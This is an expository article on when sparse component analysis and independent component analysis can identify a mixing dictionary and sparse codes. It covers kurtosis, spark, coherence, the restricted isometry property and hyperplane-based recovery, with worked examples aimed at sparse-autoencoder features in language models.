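# Identifiability of sparse component analysis without independent sources

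## Linear mixtures and what independence contributes

Sparse component analysis is a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from mixed signals. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, and the observer knows neither the weights nor the sources. Assuming that only a few sources are active at once makes the task feasible. Engineers developed such methods for audio, imaging and astronomy, where the general task is called blind source separation. Researchers now face the same problem when they look for interpretable directions in the internal activity of language models. In either setting, an algorithm will always return some answer, and identifiability concerns whether a different answer would have fitted the data equally well.

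Since the early 1990s, most work on blind source separation has instead assumed that the sources are statistically independent. This is a strong assumption, and more follows from it than one might expect.

### The mixing model and its ambiguities

Let x be one measurement, a vector of d numbers. The model is x = As. The matrix A, called the dictionary or mixing matrix, has d rows and K columns. Each column is an atom, the direction along which one source contributes to the measurement. The vector s, called the code, holds the K source values behind that measurement. Its support is the set of sources with nonzero values, and a code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Placing N measurements side by side as columns gives X = AS, where X is d by N, S is K by N, and the observer sees only X.

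This equation alone never has a unique solution. For any invertible K-by-K matrix M other than the identity, the dictionary AM with the codes M⁻¹S reproduces the data exactly. Bobin, Rapin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Sparsity and adaptivity for the blind separation of partially correlated sources* that there are infinitely many such pairs, so any method needs prior information about the sources or the mixing. Sparsity by itself is too little information if K is free. With K = N, every sample can be its own atom. Each code then has a single nonzero entry, but the solution is useless because the dictionary only copies the data.

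Some of the freedom in M is harmless. If M only permutes and rescales the columns of A, the new dictionary has the same atoms up to order and scale, and each source is divided by the factor that multiplies its atom. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, describes this family in full, along with a third freedom, which is to move a constant from a source into the mean of the data. Reordering and rescaling the sources changes neither their independence nor their sparsity, so neither assumption can remove these two ambiguities. A dictionary is therefore called identifiable, or essentially unique, when the data determine it up to the order and scale of its atoms.

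If K is at most d and the atoms are linearly independent, finding A is enough to recover the sources, because A then has a left inverse that maps each x back to its s. In the overcomplete case, where K exceeds d, there are two separate questions: whether the data determine A, and whether A and x together determine s. With d = 2 and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the measurement (1, 1) could come from any code of the form (t, t, 1 − t). These codes include the third source alone (t = 0) and the first two together (t = 1), so knowing A exactly is not enough to identify which code produced the measurement.

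Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, conclude more generally that when K > d the sources cannot be recovered from the mixing matrix, though the mixing matrix may still be recoverable from the data. Eriksson and Koivunen (2005), in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, also give separate conditions for identifiability, separability and uniqueness, for complex-valued sources. Sparsity can determine the code here where independence does not, since only one of the codes for (1, 1) has a single nonzero entry. Li, Cichocki and Amari (2004), in *Analysis of Sparse Representation and Blind Source Separation*, analysed a method that recovers the dictionary and the sources separately. It first estimates the dictionary by clustering the normalised samples, then finds the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for each sample.

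For interpreting the atoms, the dictionary A matters more than the codes s, because solving for the codes accurately does not correct wrong directions in A.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that knowing the values of some sources gives no information about the others. In the square case, K = d, the usual algorithm has two stages.

The first step is whitening, which subtracts the mean from the data and multiplies each sample by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The scale of each source is arbitrary, so we can also set every source variance to 1. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of s is then the identity. As Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) explain in *Beyond independent component analysis*, the whitened data have the form Qs for some square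 matrix Q, and their covariance is both the identity and QQᵀ, so Q must be orthogonal. This reduces the unknowns from the d² entries of A to the d(d − 1)/2 numbers that specify a rotation, along with possible reflections.

Once the data are whitened, covariances cannot help identify the sources any further, because every rotation of the whitened data has the same covariance. Factor analysis has the same problem, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes how non-Gaussian sources remove it.

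So the second stage looks for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian. The reasoning comes from the central limit theorem: a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones. A common measure is excess kurtosis, the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. If the sources are independent with variance 1 and excess kurtoses κ₁, …, κ_K, then the output along a unit vector with weights w₁, …, w_K on the sources has

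excess kurtosis = Σ w_j⁴ κ_j.

The squares w_j² add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless only one weight is nonzero. A mixture of two or more sources therefore has a smaller absolute kurtosis than the most non-Gaussian source. Forré gives the full proof. With infinitely many noiseless samples, the kurtosis criterion also has no spurious local optima, according to *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010). After finding one direction, the algorithm can search again among the directions orthogonal to it, until it has found d directions.

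Sparse sources suit this procedure well. Suppose a source is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, which is 17 for p = 0.05. Forré derives this formula but writes p for half the firing rate. Excess kurtosis is only a tool for detecting non-Gaussianity, since it is zero at p = 1/3 even though a variable with three values is far from Gaussian.

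Finite data weaken the tool further. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the kurtosis of an even mixture of R sources shrinks in proportion to 1/R, while the error in estimating it from N samples is of order 1/√N. A search that starts from a random direction in a high-dimensional space therefore has very little signal to follow.

Comon proved in 1994 that, in the square case with independent sources, an invertible A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Two or more Gaussian sources can't be separated because a vector of independent standard Gaussians has the same distribution after any rotation. The proof of identifiability uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, by which any variable that appears in two independent linear combinations of independent variables must be Gaussian. If a rotation of the sources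 also has independent outputs, each non-Gaussian source therefore contributes to only one output, and the rotation only reorders the sources and flips their signs.

When K is greater than d, the two-stage algorithm fails because K atoms in d dimensions cannot all be orthogonal after whitening, but A can still be identifiable. Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004, in a theorem that Wang and Seigal restate, that if no source is Gaussian, then for any K, A is identifiable exactly when no two atoms are collinear. Forré proves a version that allows independent Gaussian noise added to the mixture, and in which the data also determine the number of atoms.

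One Gaussian source among the rest changes matters, and Wang and Seigal settled that case. Form the d-by-d matrix aaᵀ from each atom a. The dictionary is identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of these matrices equals bbᵀ for some new direction b. The three atoms above fail the test, because b = (1, 2) satisfies

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

Independent sources do not guarantee an identifiable dictionary when one of them is Gaussian. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent exponential variables and g₁ and g₂ independent standard Gaussians, with all four independent of each other. The sources e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂ are independent, and mixing them with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives the measurement (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂). The sources e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂ are also independent, and mixing them with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) gives the same measurement. A dictionary A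 in general position is identifiable despite the Gaussian source if it has at most K = d(d − 1)/2 atoms. With more than d(d − 1)/2 + 1 atoms it is not identifiable, apart from a few small cases. For d = 1,000, the first bound is 499,500 atoms.

These theorems have corresponding algorithms. When the sources are independent, the fourth-order cumulants of x, which generalise kurtosis to several variables, form a four-way array. This array is a weighted sum of one simple term per atom, and decomposing it recovers the atoms of the non-Gaussian sources. Wang and Seigal then recover the Gaussian source's atom from the covariance.

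A source that is exactly zero most of the time cannot be Gaussian. So if sparse sources were also independent, enough data would in principle determine the dictionary for any number of atoms, even more atoms than dimensions. A theory of identifiability from sparsity is needed only when the sources are not independent.

### Why a language model's features are not independent

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes intermediate vectors of d numbers, called activations, for each token of text. Interpretability researchers search these vectors for features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as being in French or quoting a statute. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions. Interference between features stays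 tolerable because few are active on any one token. In the notation above, x is an activation, the atoms are candidate feature directions, and K exceeds d. Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that turns x into a code with K entries, typically non-negative and mostly zero, and then reconstructs x as a weighted sum of learned atoms. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with either a penalty on the code's activity or a fixed cap on the number of active entries, and the objective includes no measure of independence.

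Assuming independence is also unreasonable because the features describe text, and text has structure. A feature for chess and a feature for the word "bishop" will co-fire (be nonzero on the same token) far more often than they would if they were independent. A feature for French and one for German will almost never co-fire. Some features are nested, so a feature for dogs should be active only when a feature for animals in general is. These dependencies come from the subject matter, so a better network would represent them more faithfully. Exact independence is therefore implausible, though how strong the dependencies are in a trained transformer's activations is an empirical question.

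### Two sources that co-fire

A small example shows exactly how much dependence ICA can tolerate. It has two orthonormal atoms in two dimensions. Each source is nonzero with probability p, and both are nonzero with probability q. A nonzero source is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signs are independent of each other and of which sources are nonzero. Independence would mean q = p².

The random signs keep the two sources uncorrelated whatever q is. Whitening therefore changes only the overall scale, and ICA has a single angle θ left to choose. The output at that angle is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, with variance p for every θ, so comparing kurtoses comes down to comparing fourth moments. When one expands y⁴, the terms with odd powers of a source average to zero, which leaves

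E[y⁴] = p(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6q cos²θ sin²θ = p + ½(3q − p) sin²2θ.

If 3q is less than p, the second term is negative or zero and the fourth moment peaks at the true atoms, where sin 2θ = 0. If 3q exceeds p, the fourth moment peaks at 45 degrees and is smallest at the true atoms. ICA therefore finds these atoms if q/p, the probability that one source is active given that the other is active, is below 1/3.

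For p = 0.05 the numbers are as follows.

| Co-firing rate q | q/p | Excess kurtosis along an atom | Excess kurtosis at 45 degrees | What ICA returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (independent) | 0.05 | 17 | 8.5 | the atoms |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 17 | 13 | the atoms |
| 0.0167 | 0.33 | 17 | 17 | any rotation, all tie |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 17 | 19 | the sum and the difference |

In the last row, ICA returns (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2. Both outputs respond when exactly one source is active, and when both sources are active, their signs determine which output responds. Someone inspecting either direction would see a unit that responds to two seemingly unrelated things. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact expectations. The ICA outputs average 0.14 active entries per sample, compared with 0.10 for the true sources, so a criterion based on the number of active entries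 would favour the true atoms here, though it has its own threshold.

The limit of q/p = 1/3 is for the fourth moment. The same expansion for the sixth moment gives a limit of 1/5, so how much dependence ICA tolerates varies with the measure of non-Gaussianity.

In the second row, the sources co-fire four times as often as independent ones would, yet ICA still returns exactly the right atoms. Independence is therefore sufficient for ICA to work, but not necessary. Showing that features are dependent does not prove that ICA will fail on them, because failure depends on how strong the dependence is and what form it takes.

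Ribot and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulation. They took two uncorrelated sources and gradually moved their joint distribution from independence to strong dependence, drawing a million samples at each setting. Standard ICA algorithms recovered the true directions over the first part of the path and failed from about 60 per cent of the way onwards. *Blind source separation for imaging* (Bartels and Pinaud, 2026) gives a general bound for weak dependence. If a source has nonzero kurtosis, and noise and the dependence between sources are both small enough, ICA's criterion has an optimum whose distance from the true direction is at most a constant times the fourth root of the combined noise and dependence.

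However, that bound is hard to use for rare sources. Its measure of dependence includes the covariance between the squares of two sources, which in the example is q/p² − 1 when the variances are set to 1. In the second row of the table this covariance is already 3, which is not small, yet recovery is exact. The bound therefore supports the general point about weak dependence but does not show where the limit lies for sparse codes.

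### Weaker assumptions in place of independence

*Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) shows that an invertible A is identifiable without full independence when certain higher moments or cumulants of the sources are zero, under mild further conditions. One case it covers is sources that share a fluctuating variance. Such sources are uncorrelated, but a large magnitude in one makes a large magnitude in another more likely. The co-firing pair is dependent in the same way, through the sources' magnitudes but not their signs.

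Ribot and colleagues relaxed independence to pairwise mean independence. Under this condition, knowing one source must not change the expected value of another, though it may change the spread. An invertible A is identifiable for generic sources that meet this condition. If the condition is dropped for even one ordered pair of sources, the cumulants generically no longer determine A.

"Generic" excludes some cases that matter here. With fourth-order cumulants, the solution is unique only if the sources, scaled to unit variance, all have different fourth cumulants. The two sources in the co-firing pair are pairwise mean independent because their signs are random, but they have equal firing rates and equal fourth cumulants. Their sum and difference are also pairwise mean independent, so the true atoms and the pair that ICA returns at q = 0.02 both satisfy the assumption. Unequal firing rates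 would remove this ambiguity. Real features presumably have unequal rates, but many may be close, and separating those requires more data. Computation also limits the method, because the number of random starts that the algorithm of Ribot and colleagues needed grew about tenfold with each added dimension. They leave the case K ≠ d open.

The random signs also make the example easier for ICA. If the sources instead take only the values 0 and 1, which is closer to the non-negative codes of an SAE, co-firing above chance raises the expected value of one source given the other, so pairwise mean independence fails. Whitening makes the true atoms orthogonal only if the sources are uncorrelated. At p = 0.05 and q = 0.02 the correlation is about 0.37, so whitening leaves the two atoms about 112 degrees apart, and no orthogonal pair of directions can match both. Bartels and Pinaud face the same problem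 with correlated sources in microscopy, and avoid it by subtracting each estimated source from the data instead of forcing later directions to be orthogonal.

Another option is to leave the dependent sources unseparated. Independent subspace analysis looks for groups of sources that are independent of one another, but allows any dependence within a group. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the grouping is unique when no group can be split further. Applied to a dependent pair inside a larger mixture, this method would recover the plane that the two atoms span, but not their positions within it. If every feature depends a little on many others, as topics in text suggest, there may be no small groups to find.

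Sparsity in the sources provides a different kind of information, about which sources are active together in each sample, and it need not involve a probability distribution. The term "sparse ICA" sometimes refers instead to sparsity in the mixing matrix. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, assume that each source affects only some of the measured variables, so that A has many zero entries. Rotating the sources leaves the covariance AAᵀ unchanged but usually fills in those zeros, so they select the matrix with the fewest nonzero entries that fits the covariance. This identifies A even when every source is Gaussian, provided the pattern of zeros meets certain conditions, including that the patterns of any two columns differ in more than one place. In a transformer, the assumption would mean that each feature affects only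 a few coordinates of the activation vector, which depends on the choice of coordinate system. The sparsity of a code s does not depend on that choice, because rotating the activation space rotates the atoms but leaves s unchanged.

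## When a few measurements determine a signal from a union of subspaces

The role of sparsity is easiest to see when the dictionary A is known and only the codes are missing. Recovering s from x = As is then a problem in sampling theory, which studies when a limited set of measurements determines a signal. In the classical Nyquist-Shannon theorem, sampling at more than twice a known frequency limit determines any signal with no frequency above that limit. Lu and Do (2008) observe in *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* that such signals form a single vector space, because the sum of two of them stays within the same limit. Sparse codes do not, since adding two codes with one nonzero entry each usually gives a code with two.

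### One subspace for each support

For any set of k sources, the codes that are zero outside the set form a k-dimensional subspace of the K-dimensional space of all codes. Each choice of k sources gives a different subspace, so the k-sparse codes form a union of K-choose-k subspaces. The running example uses d = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40, which are plausible sizes for a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. These sizes give about 3 × 10⁹⁶ subspaces.

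The dictionary A compresses the K source values into d numbers. Coordinate i of x is the inner product of row i of A with the code, so each activation is one linear measurement of all K source values. Superposition is in this sense a sampling operator, and it loses information exactly when two different sparse codes can produce the same activations.

If the support were known, k measurements would usually be enough, since only k unknown values would remain. Not knowing the support doubles the number of measurements needed, which follows from a short theorem about pairs of subspaces.

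### The condition on pairs of subspaces

Lu and Do's theorem applies to any linear map A and any union of subspaces. It states that A is one-to-one on the union exactly when it is one-to-one on the sum U + V of every two subspaces U and V in the union. (The sum contains every vector u + v with u in U and v in V.)

Suppose A is one-to-one on every such sum, and two codes, s in U and t in V, give the same measurement. Then A(s − t) = 0. Since s − t lies in U + V, where A maps only the zero vector to zero, s = t.

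Conversely, suppose A is not one-to-one on some sum U + V. Then there are u in U and v in V such that u + v is nonzero but A(u + v) = 0, so Au = A(−v). The vectors u and −v both belong to the union, and they are different because u + v is nonzero. So two different signals in the union give the same measurement, which completes the proof.

The theorem is useful because a union of subspaces is not a vector space, so the usual tests from linear algebra do not apply to it. Each sum U + V is a vector space, so we only need to check whether A has full rank on that space.

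If K is at least 2k, the number of measurements d must also be at least 2k. Two supports can then have no source in common, in which case their subspaces have a sum of dimension 2k, and no linear map from 2k dimensions to fewer can be one-to-one. In the running example, the minimum is 80 dimensions.

Counting free parameters can give too low a number of measurements. Lu and Do work out the case of piecewise polynomials with unknown breakpoints. A signal made of three straight-line pieces has eight free parameters, two for each piece and two for the breakpoints. But the difference between two such signals can have five pieces, each with two parameters, so at least ten linear measurements are needed to distinguish all such signals.

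For sparse codes, the sums U + V together contain exactly the 2k-sparse codes. A is one-to-one on all of them if and only if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The spark of A is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, so the condition becomes

spark(A) > 2k.

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the previous section have spark 3, so every 1-sparse code is unique but 2-sparse codes are not. A spark of at least 3 means that no atom is zero and no two are collinear. Independent, non-Gaussian sources identify the dictionary under the same condition, but it guarantees unique codes only when at most one source is active at a time.

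*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) shows that a code for x with fewer than spark(A)/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest possible, so there is no need to search the alternatives. The difference between two different codes for the same x lies in the null space of A and therefore has at least spark(A) nonzero entries. If one code has fewer than spark(A)/2, the other must have more than spark(A)/2.

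The spark cannot exceed d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions its spark is 769, so x determines every code with up to 384 active sources. By this measure, k = 40 is far below the limit.

However, a dictionary that isn't generic can have a much lower spark. One example in 1,024 dimensions has the 1,024 unit spikes and the 1,024 sinusoids of the Fourier basis as its atoms. A train of 32 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 32 sinusoids, so these 64 atoms are dependent. A bound in Bruckstein and colleagues rules out any smaller dependent set, so the spark is 64, compared with 1,025 for a generic dictionary of the same size. If three of 4,096 atoms lie in one plane, the spark is at most 3, and the guarantee no longer covers any k above 1. Most codes may still be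 unique, because the spark is a worst-case measure. Computing the spark is also infeasible at this size, because it requires searching over subsets of atoms.

### Fewer measurements for almost every code

At least 2k measurements are needed if every k-sparse code must be unique. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed that k + 1 are enough if uniqueness may fail for a set of signals with probability zero.

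Any three of the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) are linearly independent, so the spark is 4 and some codes with sparsity k = 2 must be ambiguous. For example, the measurement (1, 1, 0) is both the sum of the first two atoms and the sum of the last two. But the planes spanned by these two pairs meet only along the line through the origin and (1, 1, 0). If the first two sources are active with unequal values, the measurement lies off this line and has no other 2-sparse code.

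The same thing happens in higher dimensions. When d is at least k + 1 and the atoms are generic, two different supports span different k-dimensional subspaces of the measurement space, which meet in at most k − 1 dimensions. There are finitely many supports, so the ambiguous codes in each subspace lie in finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Blumensath and Davies prove the result for any finite union of subspaces and almost every linear map. In the running example, 41 dimensions would be enough for almost every code, and 768 would be enough for up to 767 active sources.

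This theorem requires that, given the support, the distribution of the source values assigns probability zero to every lower-dimensional slice. Sources with a joint density satisfy this even if they are strongly correlated. The condition fails if the sources take only the values 0 and 1, because every sample in which just the first two sources fire in the example above would then give (1, 1, 0), the ambiguous measurement. Two sources that always fire with equal strength cause the same problem. Even with continuous values, any noise makes a code close to an ambiguous slice hard to distinguish from its alternative.

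### Noise and the number of subspaces

Uniqueness is a weak guarantee when measurements are noisy. Two unit atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, but their endpoints are only 0.017 apart. The codes that activate one atom or the other are √2 apart, about 80 times as far. A measurement error of one per cent is enough to mistake one code for the other.

Stable sampling rules this out by requiring constants α > 0 and β such that, for any two k-sparse codes s and t,

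α‖s − t‖² ≤ ‖As − At‖² ≤ β‖s − t‖².

Lu and Do show that this condition also reduces to sums of two subspaces. For sparse codes, α and β are therefore the smallest and largest squared singular values among all d-by-2k submatrices formed from columns of A.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) is the same requirement with the bounds placed evenly around 1. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

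(1 − δₖ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖s‖²

holds for every k-sparse s. Differences between k-sparse codes are 2k-sparse, so δ₂ₖ is the constant that matters for telling them apart. If it is below 1, x determines every k-sparse code, and the inverse map magnifies the distance between two measurements by at most 1/√(1 − δ₂ₖ).

Blumensath and Davies proved that almost every linear map with d ≥ 2k can be scaled so that δ₂ₖ is below 1. But δ₂ₖ can still be arbitrarily close to 1, and the noise amplification can be arbitrarily large. To keep δ₂ₖ below a fixed value, d must also grow with the logarithm of L, the number of subspaces.

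A packing argument shows why. Choose one unit-length code from each subspace, with every two codes at least Δ apart. Let F be the largest factor by which A stretches the distance between two codes, and G the largest factor by which the inverse map does. The L measurements then lie in a ball of radius F and are at least Δ/G apart. A ball in d dimensions has room for at most (4FG/Δ)ᵈ such points, so

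d ≥ ln L / ln(4FG/Δ).

For k-sparse codes one can choose Δ to be at least √(2/k), by giving all the active sources equal values.

For subspaces of fixed dimension, it is also enough for d to grow logarithmically with the number of subspaces L. The probability that a random matrix A badly distorts lengths in any given subspace falls exponentially with d. The sum of these probabilities over L subspaces is small once d is a large enough multiple of ln L plus a term proportional to the dimension of the subspaces. A matrix with independent Gaussian entries therefore satisfies the RIP with high probability when d is a large enough multiple of k ln(K/k), for K several times larger than k.

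In the running example k ln(K/k) is about 185, roughly a quarter of d = 768. This is encouraging, but the number of dimensions required also depends on the constant that multiplies k ln(K/k). The sufficient condition of Blumensath and Davies, with their constant for Gaussian matrices, requires more than 3,000 dimensions here even if δ₂ₖ may approach 1. With ln L about 222, their necessary condition requires only 77 dimensions even for F = G = 1, fewer than the 80 already needed for uniqueness. These two theorems leave open whether 768 dimensions are enough for a given level of stability.

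### Guarantees for practical algorithms

None of this gives a way to find the code. Trying all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports is impossible, and finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general. Two kinds of practical method replace the search.

One is ℓ1 minimisation, which is the second step of Li, Cichocki and Amari's method and can be done efficiently by linear programming. The other is orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm. It picks the atom most correlated with x, then repeatedly refits all the chosen atoms to x by least squares, subtracts the fit, and picks the atom most correlated with what remains.

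Mutual coherence gives a guarantee for both that is easy to check. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then the k-sparse code is unique, and both methods find it exactly.

Uniqueness follows from a bound on the spark. For any p atoms of unit length, the p-by-p matrix of their inner products has ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row, so the matrix is invertible and the atoms are linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ.

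Matching pursuit works under the same condition. At the first step, let m be the largest absolute source value. The correlation of x with that source's atom is at least m(1 − (k − 1)μ), even if the other k − 1 active atoms interfere as much as possible, and the correlation of x with an inactive atom is at most mkμ. The algorithm must choose an active atom if the first bound is larger than the second, which is the inequality above rearranged. The same argument applies to each later step.

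Coherence cannot be made arbitrarily small when K exceeds d. The Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((K − d) / (d(K − 1))),

which is 0.0325 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would have a guarantee only up to k = 15. Random atoms do worse: the largest of their roughly 8.4 million pairwise similarities would be about 0.19, and the guarantee would end at k = 3. For k = 40 the coherence must be below 1/79, which the Welch bound rules out for more than 875 atoms in 768 dimensions. The coherence guarantee therefore can't cover the running example, however well the atoms are arranged.

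Recovery can still succeed where the guarantee does not apply. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only k = 1. They generated 100 codes for each k, with random supports and Gaussian values, and both algorithms recovered the sparsest solution up to k = 26. Matching pursuit did slightly better than ℓ1 minimisation. In the running example, k is only about 5 per cent of d, compared with 26 per cent in this experiment, but the dictionary has more than five atoms per dimension instead of two. The experiment also measured typical success on random codes, a weaker standard than success on every code.

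The RIP is less pessimistic than coherence because it considers sets of atoms together, and the small overlaps in a set partly cancel. A standard theorem states that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.414. The theorem also covers noise and codes that are only approximately sparse. If the noise has length at most ε, the algorithm minimises the ℓ1 norm over all codes that fit x to within ε. When δ₂ₖ = 0.2, the error in the code is then at most 8.5ε, plus 3.1/√k times the sum of the absolute values outside the k largest entries. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) extends the theorem to blocks of sources.

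*Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (Blumensath, 2018) gives an algorithm that works for any union of subspaces. Each step moves the current estimate s to s + ηAᵀ(x − As), where η is the step size, and then replaces the result with the nearest point in the union. For sparse codes, this replacement keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If β ≤ 1/η < 1.5α, the algorithm reaches an error proportional to the noise in a limited number of steps. A suitable step size exists whenever the RIP constant δ₂ₖ is below 0.2.

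The drawback of the RIP is that computing δ₂ₖ by direct search is infeasible at this size. For k = 40, it depends on the singular values of about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Coherence gives the upper bound δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)μ for unit atoms, but with μ = 0.0325 the bound is 2.6, which is too large to show whether δ₂ₖ is below 1. Later work on sparse autoencoders has measured an approximate version of the RIP instead.

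| Condition | Guarantee for k-sparse codes | Largest k for d = 768, K = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ k + 1, generic A | x determines almost every code | 767 |
| spark(A) > 2k | x determines every code | 384 if A is generic |
| k < ½(1 + 1/μ) | Every code is unique, and ℓ1 minimisation and matching pursuit find it | 15 at best |
| k < ¼(1 + 1/μ) | The error of ℓ1 minimisation is at most proportional to the noise | 7 at best |
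| δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 | ℓ1 minimisation finds every code, with error at most proportional to the noise | Infeasible to check directly |

### Fewer allowed supports

So far we have allowed any k of the K sources to be active together. If some combinations never occur, the union has fewer subspaces, so A must distinguish between signals in fewer pairs of subspaces.

Eldar and Mishali study sources that come in fixed blocks, where a whole block is either available or silent, so each active block is a subspace. The uniqueness condition has the same form as before. If the true code has at most j active blocks, A must not map any nonzero code with at most 2j active blocks to zero. This condition is weaker than the spark condition for the same number of nonzero entries, because it does not apply to supports that cut across blocks.

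Their example has six atoms in four dimensions. Before scaling to unit length, the three blocks are:

- (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 1)
- (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, −1) and (1, 3, 1, 1)

Subtracting (1, 3, 1, 1) from (1, 2, 3, 1) gives (0, −1, 2, 0), which is also a combination of the two atoms in the middle block. Two different 2-sparse codes therefore produce the same measurement, but the first uses atoms from two different blocks. If only one block can be active at a time, that code is not allowed, and x determines every allowed code.

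The restricted isometry constant is 0.866 for two nonzero entries anywhere and 0.289 for two in the same block. With four nonzero entries anywhere, the RIP fails, but with four in two blocks the constant is 0.966. A constant of 0.966 is enough for uniqueness, although noise could still grow more than fivefold. To recover the code, Eldar and Mishali minimise the sum of the blocks' Euclidean lengths instead of the sum of the entries' absolute values. This finds every code with j active blocks if the block restricted isometry constant for 2j blocks is below √2 − 1.

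If the 4,096 atoms of the running example are divided into 1,024 blocks of four and ten blocks are active, there are still 40 nonzero entries, but the logarithm of the number of subspaces falls from 222 to 54. Blumensath and Davies's sufficient condition for stable recovery, again with δ close to 1, falls from about 3,000 dimensions to about 1,500. The minimum for unique, exact recovery without noise remains 80, because two disjoint sets of ten blocks still span 80 dimensions.

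Nested features also restrict the supports. Blumensath and Davies consider sources arranged in a binary tree, where a source can be active only if its parent is, so every support is a connected piece of the tree that includes the root. The number of such supports with k sources is at most the kth Catalan number, which for k = 40 is about 2.6 × 10²¹, with a natural logarithm of 49. This bound doesn't depend on K, the number of sources in the tree, so their sufficient condition again comes to about 1,500 dimensions, but now for any K. The minimum number of dimensions for uniqueness falls only from 80 to 79, since any two supports share the root.

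A language model's features are unlikely to form a single binary tree, because the root would have to be active on every token. A more realistic hierarchy has many roots and more than two children per parent, which allows more supports than the binary tree but far fewer than 3 × 10⁹⁶. So a hierarchy among features makes the codes easier to recover when the dictionary is known, even though it violates ICA's independence assumption. But when the dictionary is unknown, the missing combinations of features can be the ones needed to tell the atoms apart.

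Apart from the theorem for almost every code, these guarantees don't depend on the distribution of the sources. They cover every code on an allowed support, so they hold whether the active sources are independent, usually co-fire or rarely do. But dependence affects how many sources are active at once. If 4,096 independent sources each fire with probability 40/4,096, the number active has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 6, and almost never exceeds 80. With the same firing rates, the mean is the same for correlated sources, but hundreds may occasionally be active at once, and a guarantee for k = 40 does not apply to those samples.

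## Finding the mixing matrix from the hyperplanes that hold the data

If the dictionary is unknown, the subspaces that hold the sparse samples are unknown too. But samples with the same support lie in the same subspace, so with enough samples the subspaces show up as clusters in the data. The original form of sparse component analysis finds these subspaces first and then works out which atoms span them.

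### Sources that sometimes fire alone

Recovery is easiest when each source is sometimes the only active one, because x is then a multiple of that source's atom. In *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals*, Georgiev and Cichocki proved that A is identifiable if every source is active alone in at least two samples, and no sample with several active sources is a multiple of another sample. To find the atoms, one scales every sample to unit length and ignores its sign. The directions that occur more than once are the atoms, and their number is K. In one test, Georgiev and Cichocki mixed three landscape images and applied a wavelet transform, which makes most of the values for an image's fine detail close to zero. They recovered the mixing matrix very precisely from a single row of 320 transformed values.

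The other samples may have any number of active sources, and those sources may depend on each other in any way. But some sources, such as the child feature in a nested pair, are never active alone.

### The conditions and the two algorithms

Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki (2005), in *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures*, dropped the requirement that sources fire alone. They had presented the approach a year earlier in *Blind source separation and sparse component analysis of overcomplete mixtures* (2004). If at most d − 1 sources are active, each sample lies in the span of d − 1 atoms, which is a hyperplane through the origin (a plane, when d = 3). There is one hyperplane for each choice of d − 1 atoms. The theorem has three conditions:

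- Every d atoms are linearly independent.
- Every sample has at most d − 1 active sources.
- For every set of d − 1 sources, at least d samples have no active source outside the set, and the codes of any d − 1 of these samples are linearly independent.

The published conclusion is that A is then identifiable.

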